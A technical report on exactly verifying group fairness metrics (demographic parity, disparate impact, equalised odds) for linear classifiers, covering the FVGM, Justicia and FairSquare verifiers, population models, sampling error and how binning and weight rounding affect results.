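# Exact verification of group fairness for linear classifiers

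## What a group fairness verifier computes

Group fairness requires an automated decision rule to treat groups of people, such as women and men or younger and older applicants, alike on average. A group fairness verifier is a program that checks this. It takes a decision rule and a probability model of the people the rule applies to, and computes how likely a member of each group is to get a yes. Researchers introduced the main verifiers between 2016 and 2022. This report covers rules that are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict 1 when the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

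Ghosh, Basu and Meel, in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced the verifier FVGM, start from a rule for health insurance. They generate 1,000 artificial applicants, each with an income, a fitness level and an age group, and train a linear classifier on them. The trained rule accepts an applicant when

9.37 · income + 9.75 · fitness − 0.34 · age ≥ 9.4

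Income and fitness lie mostly between 0 and 1, and age is 1 for people aged 40 or over and 0 for younger people. The rule accepts an older applicant with probability 0.24 and a younger one with probability 0.86.

The age term is tiny and seems to explain little of the gap between the groups. It lowers an older applicant's score by 0.34 points, which an extra 0.036 of income would offset. It can change the outcome only for older people whose income and fitness together bring them to at least 9.4 but less than 9.74. The insurance setting comes from *Justicia*, a 2021 paper by Ghosh, Basu and Meel on an earlier verifier. The paper's income figures fit bell curves with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If fitness is equally spread out, and independent of income within each age group, then by a rough estimate deleting the age term would raise the older group's chance from 0.24 to about 0.31,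 still far below 0.86.

The rest of the gap comes from the applicants. In this artificial population, income rises with age and fitness falls, and the fall in fitness has the larger effect. In the Justicia version, 82% of younger people reach a fitness of 0.61, against 1% of older people. The classifier there is a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions, none about age), and it accepts 72% of the young and 18% of the old. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, later measured a difference of 0.53 between the age groups for a tree of this kind. They attributed 0.355 of it to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the two acting together, which sum to 0.508. When they lowered the income required of less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55, the difference shrank to 0.001. Neither version of the tree used age. Inspecting the weights is therefore a poor way to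 find out how a rule treats groups, and a verifier needs both the rule and the population.

### The classifier and the groups

In general form, a linear classifier with ordinary features x₁, x₂, … and sensitive features a₁, a₂, … predicts

1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where the w's and v's are weights and τ is the threshold. A sensitive feature is one across which treatment is compared, such as sex, race or age group. Its weight may be zero, as it would be if the developer had left the feature out.

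Two common machine learning methods produce rules of this form. Logistic regression turns a total s into an estimated probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and usually predicts 1 when that estimate is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when s is at least 0. Requiring an estimate of at least 0.7 only raises the threshold by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A linear support vector machine, the kind of classifier behind the insurance rule, is trained so that the boundary between yes and no leaves a wide margin between the two classes of training examples. For either method, a verifier needs only the final weights and threshold.

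With several sensitive features, a verifier treats each combination of their values as a separate group, so three categories of race and two of sex make six compound groups. This can change the result a good deal. When Ghosh and colleagues ran Justicia on Adult, a widely used census dataset, the ratio of the lowest group's chance of a positive prediction to the highest group's fell from around 0.9 with the five race categories to around 0.3 with all 40 combinations of race, sex and age group. Finer groups can never make the disparity look smaller, because the chance for one race is a weighted average of the chances for the compound groups within it, and so lies between their extremes.

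For each compound group a, the quantity to compute is the positive-prediction probability:

p(a) = Pr[prediction = 1 | group = a]

In the insurance example p(40 or over) = 0.24 and p(under 40) = 0.86.

The FVGM and Justicia papers both call p(a) the "positive predictive value" (PPV), but in statistics that term means the share of people with a positive prediction who truly belong to the positive class, Pr[true label = 1 | prediction = 1]. If a rule accepts 40 of a group's 100 applicants and 30 of those 40 are eligible, the positive-prediction probability p(a) is 0.4, while the positive predictive value in the usual sense is 0.75. When p(a) is measured on data, it is usually called the "selection rate". The two quantities also belong to different fairness criteria, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists separately: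 demographic parity compares selection rates, and predictive parity compares positive predictive values.

### Three metrics from a few probabilities

The most favoured group is the compound group with the highest positive-prediction probability, p_max, and the least favoured group is the one with the lowest, p_min. The first two metrics follow directly from p_max and p_min.

- Demographic parity gap = p_max − p_min. Zero means equal treatment. The insurance rule has a gap of 0.62.
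- Disparate impact ratio = p_min / p_max. Here 1 means equal treatment, and the insurance rule scores about 0.28.

The third metric, the equalised odds gap, also needs true labels: in the example, whether each applicant really is eligible. It compares eligible people only with eligible people, and ineligible people only with ineligible people. Write p(a, y) for the chance that a member of group a with true label y gets a positive prediction. Then

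equalised odds gap = the larger of max p(a, 1) − min p(a, 1) and max p(a, 0) − min p(a, 0),

with each maximum and minimum running over all compound groups. The first difference concerns true positive rates, the second false positive rates. A rule can have no demographic parity gap and still do badly here, for instance by accepting mostly eligible people from one group and mostly ineligible people from another.

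Fairness definitions often speak of all pairs of groups. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), for example, demographic parity among k groups becomes k(k − 1)/2 conditions, one for each pair, which for the 40 groups in Adult would mean 780 comparisons. One comparison is enough, for the following reason:

1. For any groups a and b, both p(a) and p(b) lie between p_min and p_max, so |p(a) − p(b)| ≤ p_max − p_min.
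2. The most and least favoured groups differ by exactly p_max − p_min, so the largest difference between any two groups is equal to it.

Two numbers are therefore enough to compute the first two metrics. The equalised odds gap requires four, a maximum and a minimum for each true label. Finding the extreme groups still takes computation, because each added sensitive feature multiplies the number of compound groups, but some methods can avoid checking every group individually.

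*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists equal acceptance rate, group fairness, demographic parity and benchmarking as other names for statistical parity. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that some authors also use "statistical parity" for the difference between a group's rate and the rate of the whole population, which is smaller than the gap between two groups' rates. If the two age groups in the insurance example were equally large, the overall rate would be 0.55 and each group would deviate from it by 0.31, half the gap between them.

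Ratios vary too. A common version fixes in advance which group goes on top, dividing the minority's rate by the majority's and asking only that the result be high enough. A rule that heavily favoured the minority would pass. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest catches a disparity in either direction, and nobody has to guess beforehand who is worse off. (In one passage of the FVGM paper the ratio appears upside down, with the maximum on top; the paper's formal definition and its experiments have the minimum there.)

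### The verification problem

In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) treated fairness as a problem in program verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software. A program verifier proves that whenever a program's inputs meet a precondition, its outputs meet a postcondition. For fairness, the precondition is a population model, meaning a joint probability distribution over the program's inputs, and the postcondition is a fairness inequality. The paper also describes FairSquare, an early verifier of this kind that they had already built. In *Fairness Verification in Machine Learning*, Ghosh defines the task as checking whether a classifier's fairness metric meets a given threshold for a given distribution of features.

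For a linear classifier, the verifier takes four inputs:

- the classifier, as a list of weights and a threshold;
- the population model, which for equalised odds must cover true labels as well as features;
- the metric;
- a tolerance ε between 0 and 1.

The verifier returns the value of the metric, a verdict, and the most and least favoured groups. The verdict is "fair" when a gap is at most ε, or when the disparate impact ratio is at least 1 − ε.

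People choose the tolerance. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which introduced the sampling-based verifier VeriFair, uses 0.15 for demographic parity in its benchmark. Another common requirement is a ratio of at least 0.8. The insurance rule fails both by a wide margin. When a rule is close to the threshold, the metric's value is more useful than the pass-or-fail verdict.

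The most and least favoured groups are usually unsurprising when there is one sensitive feature, but with several they can be the most useful part of the output, because they identify the people the rule treats worst. However, the description of a group can include a feature that has no effect. In one worked example, Ghosh and colleagues add sex to the insurance classifier, and Justicia returns men under 40 as the most favoured group, at 0.46, and women under 40 as the least favoured, at 0.43. Age has no effect in that calculation, so the choice of "under 40" is arbitrary: men over 40 tie with men under 40, and the same is true for women.

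### What "exact" covers

An exact verifier computes the positive-prediction probabilities without random sampling. The core problem is to find the probability that a weighted sum of random yes-or-no variables reaches a threshold, and the FVGM paper proves that its algorithm solves this exactly. So for whole-number weights, yes-or-no features and a given population model, the algorithm returns the exact probability, and a second run will give the same answer. VeriFair instead draws random cases from the population model, so its verdict has a small chance of being wrong, set at one in ten billion in its benchmark.

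FVGM's calculation is exact only for the classifier and population model it is given, once both are in the form the algorithm needs. The insurance rule has decimal weights and continuous features, so FVGM must first sort incomes and fitness levels into bins and round the weights. It then analyses a close copy of the original rule. Ghosh and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial problems simple enough for the true disparate impact ratio to be calculated from a formula. For support vector machines on five features, the true ratio averaged 0.089 over 100 random problems and FVGM's figure averaged 0.094. This error is small for most purposes, and it must have come from the binning, the rounding or the fitted population model, since the probability calculation adds none.

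A poor population model can distort the result far more. The Justicia paper gives an example, again using the tree that ignores age. If the verifier uses the same probabilities of high income and good fitness for all ages, it finds a positive-prediction probability of 0.43 for both groups, which gives a disparate impact ratio of 1. With separate probabilities for each age group, it finds 0.18 and 0.72. Both calculations are exact, but the first does not show how the tree treats older people.

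Exactness also does not help in choosing a metric. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns that achieving demographic parity does not automatically make a classifier fair.

### Measuring a metric on one dataset

Most people check a classifier for group fairness by running it on a dataset and counting the results with a toolkit such as Fairlearn or AIF360, rather than using a verifier. The formulas are the same, but they use the fraction of each group in the data that gets a yes instead of a probability.

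The guide's toy example shows how a few people can determine the equalised odds gap. It has 18 people in three groups, and the classifier accepts 3 out of 4, 3 out of 6 and 4 out of 8. The demographic parity gap is 0.25 and the disparate impact ratio is two thirds, but the equalised odds gap is 1.0, the worst possible value. Only two people in the first group have a true label of 0, and the classifier accepts both, so the false positive rate is 1. Only one person in the second group has a true label of 0, and the classifier rejects them, so the rate is 0. If it had accepted that person too, the equalised odds gap would have been a third.

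Real datasets are much larger, but compound groups divide them into small subsets, and equalised odds splits each subset in two. Albarghouthi and colleagues also worried that a given dataset might not represent the population. A population model partly addresses both concerns. It describes people who could turn up as well as those who did, and anyone can inspect its assumptions. But its probabilities usually come from a finite sample, and errors in them carry over into the metrics. Justicia proves a bound on how large those errors are likely to be for a given sample size. A count on a dataset needs no such model, and it gives the exact answer if the question is how the classifier treated those particular 18 people.

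## Describing the population

A user of an exact verifier first has to choose a population model, and the main decision is how much dependence between features to include. Fitness may vary with age and, among people of the same age, with income. A model that leaves out these links needs less data, but it can make the verifier's answer badly wrong.

### Three levels of dependence

The simplest option, the independent model, gives each feature one probability for everybody. For yes-or-no features x₁, …, xₘ and a group a,

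Pr[x₁, …, xₘ | a] = Pr[x₁] · Pr[x₂] · … · Pr[xₘ].

The group does not appear on the right-hand side, so a classifier that gives no weight to sensitive features will have the same positive-prediction probability for every group and will look perfectly fair whatever the real population is like.

The group-conditional model estimates each probability separately within each group, but treats the features as independent among members of the same group:

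Pr[x₁, …, xₘ | a] = Pr[x₁ | a] · Pr[x₂ | a] · … · Pr[xₘ | a].

The group-conditional model can represent older people being less fit than younger ones, but not richer older people being fitter than poorer older people. Such correlations between features within a group matter because a linear classifier adds features together. Suppose a rule accepts people who have both of two features, and half of each group has each feature. If the same people have both features in one group, and nobody has both in the other, the rule accepts half of the first group and none of the second. The group-conditional model gives an acceptance rate of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for both groups, and so a disparate impact ratio of 1, when the true ratio is 0.

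A Bayesian network can represent links between any features. It is a directed graph with one node per feature and no cycles. An arrow from one feature to another means that the probability of the feature at its head depends on the value of the feature at its tail, which is called a parent. Ghosh and colleagues, who use such a network in FVGM, write the joint distribution as

Pr[V₁ = v₁, …, Vₙ = vₙ] = ∏ᵢ Pr[Vᵢ = vᵢ | Pa(Vᵢ) = uᵢ],

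where V₁, …, Vₙ are all the features, sensitive and ordinary, Pa(Vᵢ) is the set of parents of Vᵢ, and uᵢ is the combination of values those parents take. If the insurance example had arrows from age to income and from both age and income to fitness, the formula would be

Pr[age, income, fitness] = Pr[age] · Pr[income | age] · Pr[fitness | age, income].

Deleting the arrow from income to fitness turns this into the group-conditional model, and deleting all the arrows turns it into the independent model.

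The options require estimating different numbers of probabilities. With ten ordinary yes-or-no features and 40 compound groups, the independent model has 10 and the group-conditional model has 400. The complete joint distribution within every group has 40 · 1,023 = 40,920. A network in which each ordinary feature has two yes-or-no parents has only 40, because each feature needs one probability for each of the four combinations of its parents' values. A network can therefore include links between ordinary features and still need less data than the group-conditional model, as long as most pairs of features have no direct link.

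Justicia can check the groups one by one or use a faster mode that searches for the extreme groups directly. In the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues published, the one-by-one mode uses separate feature probabilities for each group, but the faster mode uses one set for all groups. A user who picks the faster mode to save time therefore also gets the independent model.

### How the choice changes the answer

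The Justicia decision tree for health insurance is small enough to check by hand. It accepts an applicant with a fitness of at least 0.61 if their income is at least 0.29, and a less fit applicant if their income is at least 0.69. If fitness and income are independent, the chance of acceptance is

Pr[fit] · Pr[income ≥ 0.29] + (1 − Pr[fit]) · Pr[income ≥ 0.69].

Ghosh and colleagues give the following probabilities, with the resulting chance of acceptance in the last column.

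| | Fit | Income ≥ 0.29 | Income ≥ 0.69 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (independent model) | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 40 or over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

For everyone together, the sum is 0.41 · 0.93 + 0.59 · 0.09 = 0.43, and the independent model assigns this average to both age groups. For older people, the sum is 0.01 · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.18, which gives 0.19 with these rounded inputs; the published figure is 0.18. Almost all of it comes from the second term, because hardly any older applicants are fit. The rest face the higher income requirement, which only 18% of them meet.

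The two income conditions are not independent, since anyone with an income of at least 0.69 also has an income of at least 0.29. Ghosh and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a constraint. The constraint makes no difference in this tree, because each applicant is tested on only one of the two conditions, but it would matter in a linear classifier that gave weight to both.

Real data can produce the same reversal. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, trained classifiers on the Adult census data to predict whether a person has a high income, and imagined an employer using the predictions to set salaries. They then ran FairSquare on each classifier with three population models. One treated all features as independent. Another was a Bayesian network with a simple graph. The last was the same network with an added rule that nobody can have more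 years of education than years of age. FairSquare had to prove or disprove that women's chance of a high salary was more than 0.85 times men's. For the linear support vector machines, the verdicts were:

| Classifier | Independent features | Bayesian network | Network with education rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 4 variables | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 4 variables, adjusted in favour of women | fair | fair | fair |
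| 5 variables | fair | unfair | undecided |
| 6 variables | undecided | undecided | undecided |

"Undecided" means FairSquare reached its time limit. Across all the classifiers in the study, which included decision trees and small neural networks, FairSquare proved eleven fair under independent features and six of those eleven unfair under the plain network. Three of the six were decision trees that did not use sex.

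The published code for the adjusted four-variable classifier shows where the change comes from. The classifier uses age, sex, capital gain and capital loss, but capital gain has almost all the weight. Without the adjustment, it in effect predicts a high income for anyone with a capital gain above about $3,840. In the independent model, women and men have the same bell curve of capital gains, and by a rough calculation 35% of each exceed this threshold. In the network, women's gains average $568 and men's $1,329, and men's also vary more. About 25% of women and 38% of men then exceed the threshold, a ratio of 0.66. The adjustment lowers the threshold for women to about $1,920, which 39% of them exceed, and the ratio rises to 1.03. The education rule can have little effect here, because it changes only people's ages, and age has almost no weight.

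The adjusted classifier passes the fairness test under the independent population model, even though it would accept about 45% of women and 35% of men. It passes because the test only checks whether women do badly relative to men. The disparate impact ratio, here the men's acceptance rate divided by the women's, would be 0.78 and would fail at the same threshold of 0.85. Independent features guarantee fairness only for programs that ignore sex, and the adjusted classifier uses it. Albarghouthi and colleagues omit this condition when they describe the independent model as a trivial case in which every program will be fair.

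The verdict under the plain network was not secure either. When Albarghouthi and colleagues counted only people over 18, FairSquare could narrow the adjusted classifier's ratio only to between 0.82 and 1.12, which did not settle whether the classifier was fair.

A network can also capture the dependence between features correctly and still get the distribution of a single feature wrong. The network here draws women's capital gains from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $4,900, so it gives roughly 45% of women a negative capital gain, even though the dataset records losses as a separate feature. An exact answer for that population may be quite inaccurate for the real one.

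### Learning a network from data

Ghosh and colleagues convert the features to yes-or-no form and then learn the network with pgmpy, an open-source library, so FVGM's users do not have to draw the graph themselves. They look for a good graph with a hill-climbing search, which typically starts with no arrows, tries every way of adding, removing or reversing a single arrow, makes the change that most improves a score, and stops when no change helps. The search can therefore stop at a graph that only a larger rearrangement would improve.

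FVGM uses the K2 score, which measures how probable the observed data would be under a given graph if every value of its unknown probabilities were equally likely beforehand. For yes-or-no features it is a product with one factor for each feature and each combination of its parents' values. If that combination occurs with n₁ people who have the feature and n₀ who do not, the factor is

n₁! · n₀! / (n₁ + n₀ + 1)!

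The score has a built-in penalty for arrows that the data do not support. Suppose that eight of ten younger people and two of ten older people are fit. Without an arrow from age to fitness, the factor is 10! · 10! / 21!, or about 1 in 3.9 million. With the arrow, there are two factors of 8! · 2! / 11!, whose product is about 1 in 245,000. The arrow makes the data about 16 times more probable, so the search adds it. If five people in each age group were fit, the arrow would halve the score, so the search would leave it out.

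Once the graph is chosen, maximum-likelihood estimation sets each probability to the observed fraction. For example, if eight of ten people under 40 are fit, Pr[fit | under 40] is 0.8.

Ghosh and colleagues add the restriction that no arrow may point into a sensitive feature. The verifier sets the sensitive features as it searches for the most and least favoured groups, so these features need no probabilities of their own. The restriction also rules out arrows between sensitive features, so race and sex are modelled as unrelated even if they are related in the data. This does not distort the metrics, which depend on how features are distributed within each group, not on group size. The network can still represent any pattern of features within groups, although it may need more arrows, and the arrows need not represent causes.

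### What equalised odds adds

Demographic parity and disparate impact require the distribution of features given the group, Pr[x | a]. Equalised odds requires the distribution given both the group and the true label, Pr[x | a, y]. FVGM therefore runs twice, once on the distribution for people with true label 1 and once on that for people with true label 0.

A model that works for the whole group may fail for these subsets. Suppose two features are independent in a group, each with probability 1/2, and a person is eligible if they have at least one of them. Among eligible people, a third have both features, a third have only the first and a third have only the second. Each feature has probability 2/3 among them, and anyone who lacks one must have the other. A rule that requires both features accepts 1/3 of eligible people, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 4/9. Excluding the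 ineligible people made the features dependent. Learning a separate network for each label is therefore safer than reusing the graph for the whole population.

The Justicia paper is misleading on this point. Ghosh and colleagues write the required feature probabilities as Pr[Xᵢ | Y = 1] and Pr[Xᵢ | Y = 0], but these probabilities must also be conditioned on the group. Taken literally, their notation would give every classifier that ignores the sensitive features an equalised odds gap of exactly zero, for the same reason that the independent model gives it a demographic parity gap of zero.

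### Error from finite data

Because the probabilities in a population model are estimates, Ghosh and colleagues offer a theorem on how much data Justicia needs. With n sensitive features and m ordinary ones, they put the required number of people at

k = O((n + ln(1/δ)) · ln m / ln ε₀).

According to the theorem, with that many people, the estimated positive-prediction probability is at most ε₀ times the true one, with probability 1 − δ. Here ε₀ is at least 1, and a value of 1.1, for example, allows an overestimate of up to 10%. The O(…) leaves out a constant factor, so the formula doesn't give an actual number of people.

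A corollary extends this to the metrics. With the same amount of data and the same probability,

- estimated disparate impact ratio ≤ ε₀ · true ratio;
- estimated demographic parity gap ≤ 2ε₀ · true gap.

The bound on the gap cannot be right in general. If the true gap is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for every ε₀, so the estimated gap would also have to be exactly 0. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a certain feature, and a rule accepts whoever has it. With 100 people sampled from each group, the two observed fractions are equal only about 6% of the time, and the estimated gap averages about 0.06. Larger samples shrink the estimated gap on average but make exact equality rarer, so they don't fix the bound. With 10,000 people from each group, the fractions are equal about 0.6% of the time. The bound holds in this example under the independent model only because that model's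 assumptions make the estimated gap zero.

The source of the mistake is visible in a 2020 version of the Justicia paper, where Ghosh, Basu and Meel include a proof and state the bound without the factor of 2. They start from upper limits on the estimates for the most and least favoured groups, and conclude that the difference between the estimates also has an upper limit. But the difference also grows when the lower estimate falls, and the proof puts no lower limit on that estimate. If both true probabilities are 0.5 and ε₀ is 1.1, estimates of 0.55 and 0.45 satisfy both upper limits and differ by 0.10, but the bound on their difference is zero. Ghosh and colleagues added the factor of 2 to the main text of another version and left it out of the appendix, but the bound in this example is zero even with that factor.

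An additive bound avoids the problem. Suppose every group's estimate is within η of its true value. The highest estimate is then at most p_max + η and the lowest is at least p_min − η, so the estimated gap exceeds the true gap by at most 2η. Similarly, it falls short by at most 2η. For example, if every estimate is within 0.02 of its true value, a true gap of 0 can be estimated as anything up to 0.04.

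The theorem behind the corollary also has a problem, because its formula gives too small a sample for strict tolerances. When ε₀ is close to 1, halving the permitted overestimate doubles k. But sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. The 2020 appendix proves the corollary but not the theorem. Users who want to know how far to trust a result can instead repeatedly resample their own data with replacement, re-estimate the population model each time, and see how much the metric varies.

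### Small groups

Compound groups make this error worse. Some combinations of race, sex and age group will have few members in any dataset, and p_max and p_min, being the highest and lowest estimates, tend to come from the groups with the largest errors. If a classifier's true probability of a positive prediction is 0.25 in every group, and each group has 100 people, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.043. The estimated gap would average 0.05 with two groups, but about 0.19 with 40, where the estimated disparate impact ratio would be around 0.45. With 40 groups, the classifier would usually fail a tolerance of 0.15 even though its true probabilities are equal.

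This is a reason to be cautious about Justicia's result on Adult, where the disparate impact ratio fell sharply as the number of groups grew. Ghosh and colleagues estimated the feature distributions from test sets that each held a fifth of the data. If they used separate probabilities for each group in that experiment, part of the fall could be noise.

Networks tend to err in the other direction. If a network has no arrow from a sensitive feature to an ordinary one, it estimates the ordinary feature from all groups' data combined. That steadies the estimates for small groups but can erase real differences. Suppose 50 of 100 people in a majority group and 1 of 4 in a minority group are fit. Adding an arrow from group to fitness multiplies the K2 score by 0.8, so the search omits it. The network then assigns the minority group the pooled rate of 49%, even if its true rate is 25%. A verifier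 using that network could miss a disparity that affects the people with the least data.

A group may also have no members in the data. Its probabilities are then undefined in the group-conditional model, because calculating them would mean dividing zero by zero. A network can often still estimate them by combining estimates from other groups, so the least favoured group it finds may have no members in the dataset. The number of people in each extreme group is worth reporting alongside its probability.

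### Populations that change

Even a perfect model of last year's applicants may not fit next year's. In the Justicia example, suppose the share of older people with an income of at least 0.69 rose from 18% to 30%, while the classifier stayed the same. Older people's overall chance of acceptance would rise from about 0.19 to 0.31, and the disparate impact ratio from 0.26 to 0.42.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner note in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) that researchers usually evaluate fairness once, on a fixed snapshot of the world, and so assume that the environment, user behaviour and data are stable. But the population can shift because of outside events or the system's own earlier decisions. For example, fewer older people may apply to an insurer that rejects most older applicants.

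They simplify the problem to a series of coin tosses in which the coin's bias may change from one toss to the next. A monitor watches the outcomes and gives a range that should contain the fairness value with high probability. It can easily monitor the average of past outcomes by keeping count, but monitoring the long-run average is impossible without some assumption about how the bias changes. Their counterexample is a coin that lands tails until some unknown toss and heads from then on. Until the switch, it looks the same as a coin that lands tails forever, but its long-run average is 1 and the other coin's is 0.

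If the bias never changes, a monitor can estimate every fairness measure in the paper. Cano and colleagues also survey methods for biases that change in known ways, such as by following a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one. They conclude that no single method suits every case.

Verifying a classifier on one population model assumes that the population stays fixed. Because the model is an input, a user who expects the population to change, or who is unsure of the estimates, can edit the probabilities and run the verifier again. In the Justicia example, the older group's chance of acceptance depends almost entirely on the share of older people with an income of at least 0.69, so that is the figure to vary first.

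## Preparing the classifier for exact computation

FVGM's exact algorithm works only on yes-or-no features and whole-number weights, so the user has to convert a trained classifier, such as the insurance rule, into a similar rule of that form. This report calls the converted rule the encoded classifier. The conversion needs care because every later result is about the encoded classifier.

### Cutting features into bins

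Discretisation replaces a continuous feature with a set of bins. Each bin has a yes-or-no indicator, which is 1 for people whose value falls in that bin. If the feature has weight w and the people in bin i have an average value of μᵢ, Ghosh and colleagues give that bin's indicator the weight w · μᵢ. Everyone in the bin then gets the points that the original rule would give for the bin's average value. Features that are already yes-or-no keep their weights, and a feature with several categories becomes one indicator per category.

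The method works because each person's value gets closer to the bin's average as bins get narrower. This reason is simpler than the law of large numbers, which Ghosh and colleagues use to justify the method.

Averaging over wide bins can hide a difference between groups. Suppose that income and fitness are independent and normally distributed within each age group, all with a standard deviation of 0.12. Older applicants have a mean income of 0.575 and a mean fitness of 0.33, while the means for younger applicants are 0.43 and 0.73. These figures are chosen to reproduce the published acceptance rates of 0.24 and 0.86. Among people with incomes between 0.5 and 0.75, the older ones then average 0.61 and the younger ones 0.57. That difference contributes about 0.36 points in the original rule, slightly more than the age term, but using one average for everyone in the bin removes it.

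### Whole-number weights

Multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged. The user can therefore multiply them all by a constant, such as 100, and then round them to whole numbers. The FVGM paper mentions multiplying only the weights of the binned features, but the threshold and the other weights must be multiplied by the same constant. If the threshold stayed at 9.4 while the weights were multiplied by 100, the rule would accept almost everyone.

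The table shows the insurance rule with the range from 0 to 1 divided into four equal intervals for both income and fitness. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the midpoint of each interval in place of the average value in that interval.

| | Before rounding | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 10 | Multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, lowest quarter | 1.171 | 1 | 12 | 117 |
| Income, second quarter | 3.514 | 4 | 35 | 351 |
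| Income, third quarter | 5.856 | 6 | 59 | 586 |
| Income, top quarter | 8.199 | 8 | 82 | 820 |
| Fitness, lowest quarter | 1.219 | 1 | 12 | 122 |
| Fitness, second quarter | 3.656 | 4 | 37 | 366 |
| Fitness, third quarter | 6.094 | 6 | 61 | 609 |
| Fitness, top quarter | 8.531 | 9 | 85 | 853 |
| Age 40 or over | −0.34 | 0 | −3 | −34 |
| Threshold | 9.4 | 9 | 94 | 940 |

With a multiplier of 1, the age weight rounds to 0, so the direct effect of age disappears. A multiplier of 10 keeps most of that effect, and 100 keeps all of it.

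Each person has one active bin per feature, and rounding changes each number by at most 0.5. With n features and a threshold, the total rounding error is at most (n + 1)/2 after multiplication, or (n + 1)/(2 · multiplier) in the original points. For the three features of the insurance rule, that is 2 points with a multiplier of 1, 0.2 with 10 and 0.02 with 100. A classifier with 50 features could still be off by about a quarter of a point with a multiplier of 100.

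A larger multiplier makes the exact algorithm slower and increases its memory use, because its table of intermediate results grows in proportion to the weights. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 makes the table about ten times as long.

Ghosh and colleagues allow FVGM at most 10 bins and try multipliers from 1 to 100. They tune both values by comparing the encoded classifier with the original on held-out validation data.

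Ghosh and colleagues' earlier conversion for Justicia is riskier for small weights. They scale the weights and threshold to lie between −1 and 1, then round them to integers. As described, this would leave only −1, 0 and 1, so the description presumably omits a multiplication. They also suggest setting small weights to zero to keep Justicia's logical formula short. In the insurance rule, the weight on age would be the first set to zero.

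### How bins and rounding change the answer

Using the bell curves above, the acceptance rates of the encoded insurance rule are as follows.

| Encoding | 40 or over | Under 40 | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 4 bins, multiplier 1 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 4 bins, multiplier 10 or 100 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 10 bins, multiplier 1 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
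| 10 bins, multiplier 10 or 100 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 20 bins, multiplier 100 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 40 bins, multiplier 100 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The four-bin results are poor because the age term decides the outcome for about 48% of older applicants, compared with about 7% in the original rule. These applicants fall into pairs of income and fitness quarters whose midpoints add up to 1. For every such pair, the score before the age term happens to be high enough for a younger applicant but too low for an older one. For example, someone in the third quarter for income and the second for fitness has midpoints of 0.625 and 0.375 and a score of 9.51, while a younger applicant needs 9.4 and an older one needs 9.74. Rounding the age weight to 0 therefore accepts the whole 48%, and keeping it rejects them.

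Binning is the main source of error here once the multiplier reaches 10. With ten bins, an applicant's income and fitness can each be up to 0.05 from the midpoint of their bins, and together these differences can change the score by up to 0.96 points. Rounding adds at most 0.2 points at a multiplier of 10, so a larger multiplier helps little until the bins are narrower.

FVGM uses bin averages from the data and picks the best setting it finds, so its result for this rule could be better than those in the ten-bin rows. In the published accuracy test, its average disparate impact ratio was close to the true average, but averaging can cancel out overestimates and underestimates on individual problems.

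### Bins that exclude each other

Each person's income falls in exactly one bin. An algorithm that treats the bin indicators as independent gives some probability to people whose income falls in two bins or none.

For a feature with four equally likely bins, each indicator is 1 with probability 0.25. If the indicators were independent, exactly one would be 1 with probability 4 · 0.25 · 0.75³ = 0.42. The other 58% of the probability would go to combinations that no person can have, with either no indicator equal to 1 (0.32) or two or more (0.26).

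For the insurance rule with four bins and a multiplier of 100, treating the bin indicators as independent raises the older group's computed acceptance rate from 0.11 to about 0.3 and lowers the younger group's from 0.94 to about 0.6. The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.11 to about 0.5, which makes the rule look fairer than it is. The average score in each group is still correct, but the scores are too spread out because the calculation includes impossible applicants who get points from several bins or from none. This puts more older applicants above the threshold and more younger ones below it.

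The repair is to treat income as one variable with several possible values. If bin i has probability pᵢ and weight wᵢ, then

Pr[total ≥ τ] = Σᵢ pᵢ · Pr[rest of the total ≥ τ − wᵢ],

where the rest of the total comes from the other features. (If the features are correlated, the second probability must be the one for people in bin i.) An older applicant needs 974 points from income and fitness, because the threshold is 940 and age subtracts 34. The calculation goes through the income quarters in turn:

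| Income quarter | Probability | Points | Needed from fitness | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.003 | 117 | 857 | 0 |
| Second | 0.263 | 351 | 623 | 0.0002 |
| Third | 0.662 | 586 | 388 | 0.078 |
| Top | 0.072 | 820 | 154 | 0.748 |

Multiplying each row's probability by the chance in the last column and summing gives 0.11. This takes no more work than the faulty version, because one variable with k values has k branches, while k separate indicators have two branches each.

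FVGM can learn from data that the bins of a feature exclude each other, because its Bayesian network can include arrows between them. But whether the tenth bin can be active depends on all nine others, and fully describing ten bins takes an arrow between every pair, 45 in total. The hill-climbing search may not find them all, and the method has no separate step to enforce the exclusion. A network with one node per feature, and one value per bin, would avoid the problem.

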